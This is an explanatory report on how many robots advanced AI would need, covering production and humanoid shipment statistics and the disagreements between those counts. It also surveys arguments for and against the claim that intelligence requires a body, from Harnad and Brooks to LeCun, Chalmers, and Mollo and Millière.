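# How much robotic hardware advanced AI would need, and whether AI needs a body to become more capable

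## The two questions and the robots that exist today

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers in data centres, and most of them interact with the world through text, images and code. This report covers two questions. The first is how many robots or other machines a highly capable AI would need to act in the physical economy, keep itself running, or take over the work that people now do by hand. The second is whether an AI must interact with the physical world, through a body or through experiments, to keep becoming more capable.

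People often argue about both questions at once, but the two can have different answers. Suppose an AI can outdo every human mathematician, programmer and strategist without touching anything. It still could not lay bricks, and replacing the people who do would take millions of machines. Or suppose that intelligence stops growing at some point without physical experience. A few hundred robot arms in a laboratory might supply that experience, so AI would need bodies, but not many of them.

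### What "need" and "interaction" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "need", which can refer to any of five thresholds:

- getting better at cognitive work, such as mathematics, programming or planning, where everything that goes in and comes out passes through a computer;
- learning physical skills, such as folding a shirt or feeding a cable through a car door;
- running experiments, which someone or something has to set up, watch and clear away;
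- sustaining itself without people, which means keeping power stations, chip factories and data centres in repair and building new ones;
- doing all the manual work in the world.

The amount of hardware needed could differ by many orders of magnitude between thresholds. An AI might get better at cognitive work with no machines beyond the computers it runs on. It can have human technicians run experiments, as long as they are willing. Self-sustenance is harder because it excludes human help. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Such systems could still be far from doing all manual work, since they would need mines, chips and electricity but not haircuts or restaurant meals.

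"Interaction" is just as ambiguous. In the strictest sense, it requires a body, with sensors and moving parts that let a system act on the physical world and perceive the results. Researchers call this embodiment. A looser sense includes any environment that responds to what the system does, so a program can interact without a body by playing a video game, or by writing code, running it and reading the error message. The loosest sense includes learning from recordings of the physical world, such as videos or logs of a robot's movements. A model that learns only from video may see ten thousand cups fall off tables, but it can't push one to test its prediction. Evidence that AI benefits from trial and error in software therefore doesn't show that it needs a body. Similarly, a model may learn some physics from video and still need trial and error.

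A robot, in the broad sense used in production statistics, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of a computer. Its actuators are the parts that turn a control signal into motion or force, such as the motor in an elbow joint. Cranes, milling machines and lorries also have actuators, and an AI with access to their controls could use them, so a count of robots understates how much machinery an AI could control. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human form that can use workplaces and tools made for people. Statistics on humanoids depend on how closely a robot must resemble a human to be counted.

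Many newer robots run on a robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. Some of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, either to do a job or to record examples for a model to learn from. Teleoperation also makes demonstrations hard to interpret. If a robot loads a dishwasher while a person steers it from the next room, we learn that the hardware can do the job, but not whether any AI could control it well enough.

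### Robots in use and in production

The robots that already do physical work in large numbers do not look like people. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2024. Most are arms fixed in place on a factory line. Amazon passed a million robots in its warehouses in mid-2025, many of them low, wheeled machines that carry shelves. The federation's total excludes these carriers because it covers only manipulators with at least three axes of movement.

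Those figures describe the stock of robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each of five types the world made in 2025. They also calculated each type's doubling time, meaning how long yearly output takes to double if it follows the 2022 to 2025 trend.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Where demand comes from |
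|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | mostly research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | especially electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | mostly household vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | various, with a recent military surge |

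The rows add up to almost 50 million robots in a single year. That total is close to useless for judging how much human labour robots could replace, because most of them are floor-cleaning robots. Robotic arms are a better guide to industrial work, and their output is growing slowest. Manufacturers were building roughly hundreds of thousands of arms a year in the 1990s, and growth levelled off for a long time before China's industrial expansion revived it in the 2010s.

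Denain and Rivière doubt their own figure for humanoids, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted the machines for something other than productive work. They give more weight to quadrupeds, which have customers with practical uses for them. Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics on quadruped prices by over 90 percent, and an entry-level model now costs about $1,600.

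### Counting humanoids

Humanoids attract most of the attention because a human-shaped machine could in principle do a human job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Published statistics also vary more for humanoids than for any other type of robot, with totals for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 to more than 40,000.

The lowest figure comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, as TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reported. Two other market-research firms gave higher figures. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and International Data Corporation (IDC) counted nearly 25,000, which Koetsier (2026) breaks down by maker in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Two Chinese industry bodies gave the highest figures. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance credited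 Chinese makers alone with over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). At a conference covered by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put Chinese shipments above 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total.

The counts differ partly because a robot can be recorded when it is built, shipped or sold. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the listing prospectus of Unitree, one of the two largest makers. In 2025 the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, partly because some customers had not formally accepted their machines by the end of the year. The highest and lowest figures differ by about 10 percent, which is enough to affect rankings. IDC placed Unitree second for 2025, behind the Shanghai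 firm AgiBot at about 5,200, while Unitree announced more than 5,500, according to CGTN (2026). But a gap of this size is too small to explain the difference between totals of 19,100 and 25,000, let alone 40,000.

In *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*, 胡 (2026) set the IDC and Smart Analytics figures side by side and noted that they differ, but did not say where. Subtracting the two leading makers' shipments from each total shows where most of the difference lies.

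| Firm that counted | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | under 6,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC has the highest total of the three and the lowest figure for Unitree. Its total is higher because it counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do. The most likely reason is that IDC defines humanoids more broadly. Its 2025 data, as reported by IT Brief Australia, attributed 66.3 percent of the market's revenue to two-legged models, so about a third came from other designs. IDC also names Booster Robotics among the leading shippers of 2026, but the company is not in Counterpoint's top five, where fifth place went to a company with 650 robots. Small, cheap models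 may account for some of the remaining difference. 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reported from the same IDC study that makers had begun selling small humanoids online to Chinese households for companionship and teaching children.

The difference between the AgiBot figures is harder to explain, and the company has not resolved it. In September it gave 胡 a figure of more than 8,600, which matches IDC's. A month later it quoted Counterpoint's 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

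The two Chinese industry totals deserve less trust. 廖 notes that the report behind the 40,000 does not include its counting method, and neither does an earlier one that put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400. If AgiBot and Unitree together shipped between 13,600 and 16,700 robots, other Chinese makers must have shipped at least 23,000 for the 40,000 total to be correct. But Counterpoint's figures for its third, fourth and fifth largest makers, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju, add up to fewer than 3,000. Only a very broad definition of humanoid, or a count that includes something other than deliveries, would explain the difference.

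Estimates for 2025 were closer together. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments, according to Fortune (2026), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch AI's estimate of production. The research firms also roughly agree on growth. Counterpoint reports a rise of nearly 300 percent in a year, which is an almost fourfold increase, or a doubling about every six months. Denain and Rivière found the same rate for 2022 to 2025 but warned against trusting it. Smart Analytics' numbers imply a slightly slower doubling, and IDC's imply a doubling every five months. The trend has therefore held for at least another half-year, though the number of robots it started from is still small.

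Growth in humanoid shipments seems to have continued through the summer. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported on 4 December that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 from July to September. The average for each of the two previous quarters was about 11,000. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of 2026 is therefore more than 38,000, and adding its 16,000 for 2025 gives about 54,000 humanoids in 21 months. Factories operate more than eighty ordinary industrial robots for each of these humanoids.

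### Who buys humanoids, and for what

Chinese companies made about 95 percent of the humanoids that IDC counted, and customers in China bought about 78 percent. IDC counted only tens of units each from the American firms Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Apptronik in 2025, mostly for pilot tests, and classed Tesla's robot as still in internal testing. Shipment counts may leave out robots that a company builds for its own use, so the American numbers could be somewhat too low. The average price of a humanoid worldwide fell in a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000.

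IDC found that 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, stage performance and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. Counterpoint, which uses slightly different categories, found a similar pattern. Entertainment, research and data production together accounted for over 60 percent, service and guidance (such as greeting customers in a shop) for about 19 percent, manufacturing for 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics for 5 percent.

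Smart Analytics' figures appear to contradict both. In its count, reported in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. Commercial uses may account for most of that share, and they can include entertainment as well as physical work. AgiBot's small X2 model, for example, sells widely to Chinese businesses that rent robots out for shows.

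Public entertainment and retail have lately grown fastest. Counterpoint attributed most of the third quarter's increase to parks, shops and other public places. In late September a theme park in Zhuhai placed more than 300 AgiBot robots at over a hundred spots to perform, guide visitors and play table tennis with them, and a cookware chain put another 100 in its shops as sales guides, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026). Public policy also raises demand. IDC credits part of China's growth to local governments, industrial parks and state-owned firms that have sponsored and bought robots, so sales are an imperfect measure of the robots' worth to employers.

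The data-collection centres buy humanoids to record them in motion, and developers train models on the recordings. Many of today's humanoids are therefore used to train later ones, and sales of these training robots depend on how much physical experience developers believe a robot's model needs.

Factories still have few humanoids, although that is where the robots would have to replace human labour on a large scale. UBTECH, whose customers are mainly carmakers and electronics manufacturers, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and teams of its robots have sorted, carried and inspected parts on trial production lines. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing and warehousing imply roughly 4,000 humanoids in those sectors worldwide in the first half of 2026. Manufacturers made about 285,000 robotic arms in the same six months if production held at its 2025 rate.

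## The case that intelligence needs a body

Humanoids in data-collection centres help other robots learn physical skills, but some psychologists, linguists and roboticists argue that any system needs a connection to the physical world to become fully intelligent. Their reasons concern how words get their meaning, how intelligence evolved, how animals learn to see, and how little text can teach about the world. People often cite these arguments together, but they support different conclusions. One implies that a camera might be enough, while another implies that the machine must be able to move itself around.

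### How words get their meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have any meaning of their own. Most AI at the time was symbolic, meaning that programs stored tokens such as HORSE and combined them by explicit rules that depended only on the tokens' shapes. People who read the output know what a horse is, but the program can connect HORSE only to other tokens.

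Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each character is defined only by other characters, so looking them up never leads to an actual thing. He thought this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone would have no way to work out what any character meant. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in the same position as this first-language learner.

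Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. A system would first form analogue copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina. These would let it tell two horses apart, but not recognise either as a horse. For that, it would need to learn which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn them. Once the system had grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it could define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise one without having seen one before. Most words could get their meaning from other words in this way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, treats the number of words that need direct grounding as a question about the structure of dictionaries.

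Harnad's argument therefore makes sensory contact with the world necessary for meaning, but it doesn't clearly require a body. He listed manipulating objects among the human abilities a theory of the mind must explain, but his final test is only whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A system with a camera might pass that test.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was also writing about symbolic AI, whereas today's language models are neural networks. But words are symbols too, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the problem for text, which is no more grounded than the tokens in a symbolic AI program.

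The linguists Bender and Koller made the best-known version of this argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something outside language that a speaker could intend to communicate by using it. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. A model trained only to predict text is given many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so they conclude that it cannot learn which *i* goes with which *e*, however much text it gets.

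In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends back a stock compliment, because it has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any object. Later, when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

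Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models handle such questions far better, which counts against the prediction that a system trained on text will give itself away. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help, because people constantly say new things about new situations and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument assumes that the octopus can only memorise. If it could infer from years of messages what the islands must be like, it might cope with situations that nobody had described. Philosophers still disagree about whether a text-trained model can do something similar.

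Even if Bender and Koller are right about text, their argument does not show that AI needs a body. In another of their examples, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say it could not learn to execute Java. The model lacks examples of inputs and outputs, which an ordinary computer can supply. They also accept that a model could learn some of the meaning of English from photographs paired with text, or from conversations marked as successes or failures. Developers now train leading models on captioned images and let those models run the code they generate. The argument does not cover such models because it applies to systems that learn from form alone.

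### Robots, evolution and reasoning

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. He meant that the system needs sensors and actuators, and he explicitly ruled out typed input and output. Of all the positions in this section, his is the clearest claim that intelligence in general requires a body.

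Brooks backed the hypothesis with robots his group built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drinks cans from people's desks. A conventional program would have built a model of the room, located the can in it and planned a path for the arm. Herbert had no such model, and its control modules did not send each other messages. One module found cans with a laser and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The modules for the arm monitored the wheels and extended the arm when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed on anything that broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

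Brooks's explanation was that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need to store a description of it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued that for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit models of the world just get in the way.

Brooks used evolution to connect physical skills, such as stealing cans, with abstract ones, such as proving theorems. By his timeline, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive, because those abilities took nearly all of evolutionary history to develop.

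Brooks also considered and rejected the opposite reading, that progress may have sped up because evolution had developed symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That is a fair point about robots, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, since neither kind of robot did much of it.

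Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from similar facts about evolution. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that when researchers first attached cameras and arms to computers that could already reason, in the early 1970s, the reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess as well as the top 100 human players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

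Tasks that people find hard are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain had become very good at both. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We are not very good at it, but this wasn't obvious until recently because we had no competitors.

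He also blamed a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the computers of 1991 were about a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement, and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations per second. A single graphics chip can now exceed that. Unless his estimate was far too low, slow computers no longer explain why robots lag behind.

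Brooks thought reasoning was simple for a creature that could already perceive and move, whereas Moravec thought it was simple in absolute terms. Evolutionary history is consistent with both views, because every animal that reasons could perceive and move before it could reason. If Brooks is right, a computer without a body lacks the foundation that makes reasoning possible, but if Moravec is right, it can leave out the hardest part of intelligence and still reason well. Chess programs support Moravec's view, at least for chess.

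Moravec expected reasoning to advance without bodies. He predicted that the conventional AI industry would perfect reasoning while roboticists worked up from perception and movement, and that someone would combine the results in the 2030s. His paradox is better evidence that physical skill will arrive after reasoning than that intelligence needs a body, although people sometimes cite it for the second claim.

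Moravec thought robots were the best way to reach full intelligence. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) gave an early version of the argument, placing roving vehicles on the direct path to machines equal to humans. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) added examples from biology. Clams and octopuses are both molluscs, but clams stay in one place and have very simple nervous systems, while octopuses roam, have large brains and can learn to open a container of food. A moving animal keeps meeting new situations and can die if it responds badly, so evolution favours animals that respond well.

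He presented this as an analogy and called mobile robots the "most likely route" to common sense, so he was claiming that mobility is useful rather than necessary. In his account, mobility matters because it rewards an animal for handling novelty, but a training process can reward that in other ways. A program that has to predict the next line of a physics textbook, a court judgment and a bug report also faces a varied environment, without moving.

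Brooks tried to show that abstract thought could grow out of physical skill. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) described plans for a robot with vision, hearing and dexterous hands that would "learn to 'think'" by building on bodily experience, one level of abstraction at a time. A robot that progressed in this way from handling blocks to doing algebra would have been strong evidence for the physical grounding hypothesis, which Brooks had described as empirical. The AI systems that now do advanced mathematics learned mostly from text and code, which counts against the hypothesis as he stated it.

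### Learning by acting

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on whether an animal has to move to learn to see. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small basket on the opposite side, and bars and pulleys moved the basket to match the first kitten's movements. In this setup, called a yoked design, both kittens saw almost the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

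Held and Hein then tested how well the kittens could use their eyes. The active kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop. The passive kittens did not reliably do these things, although their pupils reacted normally to light.

The kitten experiment is the best evidence that watching is no substitute for acting. The passive kitten received something very like a video of the active kitten's experience, but did not learn from it to guide its own movements. This is a reason to doubt that showing a model enough video will produce a skilled robot. Roboticists have since run a version of the experiment on a mobile robot with a simple learning rule. The robot's visual system and behaviour developed differently when it moved itself than when something else moved it.

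The experiment shows less about intelligence in general. The active and passive kittens both had bodies, so it did not compare embodied systems with disembodied ones. All the important tests involved using sight to guide movement, and none required solving a problem. The passive kittens may also have stopped paying attention to a scene they could not influence. Their deficit was temporary, and they passed the tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room. Their hours of passive viewing may even have helped them catch up, but the experiment had no comparison that could show this.

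For machines, that recovery may matter more than the original failure, because it suggests that a learner could get most of its experience by watching and then need only a little practice. The passive kitten could see what happened but had no access to the commands that the other kitten's brain was sending to its legs. A robot's log can record motor commands alongside camera images, so one robot's actions can become training data for thousands of others. A program can also act and see the results in a simulator. The experiment supports the conclusion that animals need to act to gain physical skill, but it doesn't show that every AI needs its own body, or that reasoning needs one at all.

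Children learning to talk are a parallel case. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. They also cite a study in which infants in English-speaking families learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Interaction with another person clearly helped, but it is hard to tell from these results how much of the benefit depends on sharing a room and how much on getting a response.

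### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that language models get the wrong kind of data. He compares the text used to train one with what a four-year-old has seen. The data scientist Tho Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, recorded an early version of the calculation. A large language model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that these models process, at about two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second:

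16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is nearly 60 times the text, a ratio LeCun rounded to 50. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* reports different, more recent figures that he gave in an interview.

| | Early version | Recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Size of the text | about 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
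| Visual data per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Time awake | 16,000 hours | about 15,000 hours |
| What the child has seen | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data compared with the text | about 50 times as much | about the same |

By LeCun's estimate, a child no longer takes in more data than a language model is trained on, because models now train on several times as much text and his figure for the data rate of human vision is a tenth of what it was. The comparison has shifted by a factor of 50 between versions, so it depends heavily on its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is how many bytes to count for each nerve fibre.

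LeCun can still argue that the two kinds of data differ in quality. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text on the internet, and a child gets the same number of bytes just by looking around. Most of what the child sees is redundant, because one moment looks much like the next, but LeCun considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest. That works only if the parts are related, as they closely are in video, where objects persist, fall and block each other from view in regular ways.

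Predicting video pixel by pixel works badly, however. A model can't predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, converts a scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, which can omit the individual leaves. The result is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will develop. LeCun is betting $1 billion that this approach will succeed where language models fall short.

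Collecting this much visual data doesn't require a robot. By LeCun's own comparison, people upload 15,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so YouTube receives more than 17,000 times a four-year-old's visual experience each year. His calculation also counts only the optic nerves, which leaves out what a child learns by touching, lifting or dropping things. If LeCun is right, AI needs to learn from something richer than text, and a body is one way to collect it. Held and Hein's experiment with passive kittens is a reason to doubt that video would be enough for physical skill, but LeCun's byte count is not.

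### Embodied AI and spatial intelligence in 2026

Interest in embodiment revived after language models became successful. *A call for embodied AI* (2024), a position paper by Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues, proposed embodiment as the next step towards general intelligence. They contrasted language models, which learn from a fixed dataset, with agents that perceive, act, remember and keep learning.

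Brooks also still holds his position. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks wrote that embodied AI is "having its moment in the sun". Brooks used the occasion to publish the full text of a 2011 paper that makes the case for embodied intelligence.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li makes a related case for what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and reason about objects, distances and movement in three dimensions. In *From Words to Worlds*, she described language models as "wordsmiths in the dark". She wrote that leading models that process both images and text did little better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, according to passages quoted in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*. She added that they could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics. Li wrote this in late 2025, and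 such claims go out of date quickly. A weakness in one generation of models also doesn't show whether a body, more video or a better model would fix it.

Her remedy is mostly software. At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, she repeated that language alone is not enough and called for models of the three-dimensional world, according to The Cryptonomist's *Spatial Intelligence AI* (2026). Her company, World Labs, builds such models. She expects them to be useful in gaming and healthcare as well as robotics, so she is not arguing that every intelligent system needs a body.

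Some of Li's remarks could support a stronger claim. "You can't put out a fire with language alone," she said in a talk covered by TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*. That is true, since the crew needs bodies, but a fire chief who directs the crew by radio uses little except language and still needs to understand how fire spreads through a building. In the same talk, Li called continuous learning essential for world models in robotics and other embodied settings, but that claim covers only systems that act in the physical world.

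Even for robots, Fei-Fei Li does not assume that all practice must be physical. In July 2026 World Labs announced it had bought SceniX, a company co-founded by the roboticist Yunzhu Li. In *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), the founders discuss building simulations from real scenes, training robots in them, and then returning the robots to the real world. A robot trained this way would still need a body to do its job, but it could do much of its learning before it had one.

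## The case that intelligence can grow without a body

At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) hoped that machines would one day compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and asked which fields to start with. Many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

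Turing planned to write a program like a child's mind and then educate it, and he accepted that this pupil would have no legs and might have no eyes. He thought the case of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, showed that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He also guessed that the higher kinds of thinking use very little of the brain's storage and that most of it holds visual impressions. He expected a billion binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, to be enough for a machine to hold a convincing typed conversation, "at any rate against a blind man". Today's large language models take up thousands of times as much.

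Keller is weaker evidence than Turing assumed. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that she could still touch, smell, taste and feel her own body, and that she was not born deaf or blind. Her life shows that a mind can develop with few senses, which leaves open whether it could develop with none.

### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, the claim that anyone who has a thought must be able to sense something, or have been able to earlier. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his arguments apply equally to a version that also requires movement.

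The thesis might be true of humans but not of every possible thinker. Chalmers thinks that, given human biology, a person born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. That would make sensing one of the causes of human thought, but it wouldn't show that all thought requires sensing. People also need oxygen to think, but it doesn't follow that every thinker must breathe. Chalmers notes that Aristotle and Aquinas both tied human thought to the senses but held that angels could think without them.

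To test the wider claim, Chalmers asks whether a pure thinker could exist, a being that has never had senses or even mental imagery. The medieval philosopher Avicenna came close with his floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, but still certain that he exists. Chalmers's example is an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. This description contains no obvious contradiction, and Chalmers holds that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible unless someone finds a specific reason it isn't.

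Several theories might supply such a reason. Some psychologists hold that concepts consist partly of sensory experience, and some philosophers hold that thinking consists partly of bodily processes or actions. Each theory can be applied to some thoughts (the weak version) or to all of them (the strong version). The weak versions are plausible, since it is hard to imagine how anyone could fully grasp "red" without ever seeing the color. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and Chalmers finds little support for them, especially in the case of mathematical thought.

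A pure thinker would have a narrow mental life. It could use concepts such as cause, law and truth, and even speculate that the outside world contains quantities related in certain ways. But it could not fully grasp "loud" or "painful", know how to ride a bicycle, or think specifically about water or Barack Obama. Language would remove some of these limits. A being that received text could learn the name "Obama" from sentences about him, as most people did, and then think about him, though it would still understand "red" only through other people's descriptions.

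Chalmers gives a good argument against the claim that thought without sensing is impossible in principle. But Avicenna's man starts out fully formed, and the arithmetical AI simply begins to think, so neither has to learn anything. A believer in embodiment could accept that pure thinkers are possible and still say that nobody can produce one without giving it a body first. To answer that, a defender of bodiless AI has to say what the AI would learn from.

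### How text could connect to the world

Language models learn mostly from text, and the symbol grounding argument holds that text connects words only to other words. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière dispute this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first released in 2023; journal version February 2026). They found that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations.

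| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs in the world |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by it |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a database |

All of these kinds of grounding except the referential kind connect one representation to another, which leaves open how the second representation came to be about anything. That includes sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image helps only if the image is already about dogs, and a computer stores an image as just another set of numbers. Mollo and Millière conclude that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

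On their account, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire, because smoke can't be wrong. So the second condition is that evolution, learning or training kept the state because the information it carried helped the system succeed. For example, evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, its signal is an error.

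Mollo and Millière argue that text-trained models can meet the first condition because the people who wrote the text were responding to the world, so their writing carries information about it. Even word order carries some of this information. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. The chain from the world to the model is long, but people rely on long chains too. Most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it because we learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way.

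The selection condition is harder to meet. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage, in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate well. If raters favour true answers, training keeps the internal states that help to produce them, and whether those answers are true depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board.

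Their account also implies that a body isn't enough to ground a model's words. In a 2022 robot system called SayCan, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for other software to carry out. The model never learned from whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements didn't help ground the model's words. Newer robot models do learn from the results of their actions, and Mollo and Millière wrote in 2026 that some of these models' internal states persist through training because they help the robot choose actions that work.

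Harnad disagreed, replying in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that some words must be grounded directly. His work on dictionaries suggests that about 1,000 such words are enough to define all the rest, but he argues that the learner itself must be able to recognise and handle the things they name. Someone who has never seen uranium has seen and lifted other metals, whereas a model trained on text has no directly grounded words. Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people makes models substantially different from humans, but they don't think it prevents a model's words from referring to things.

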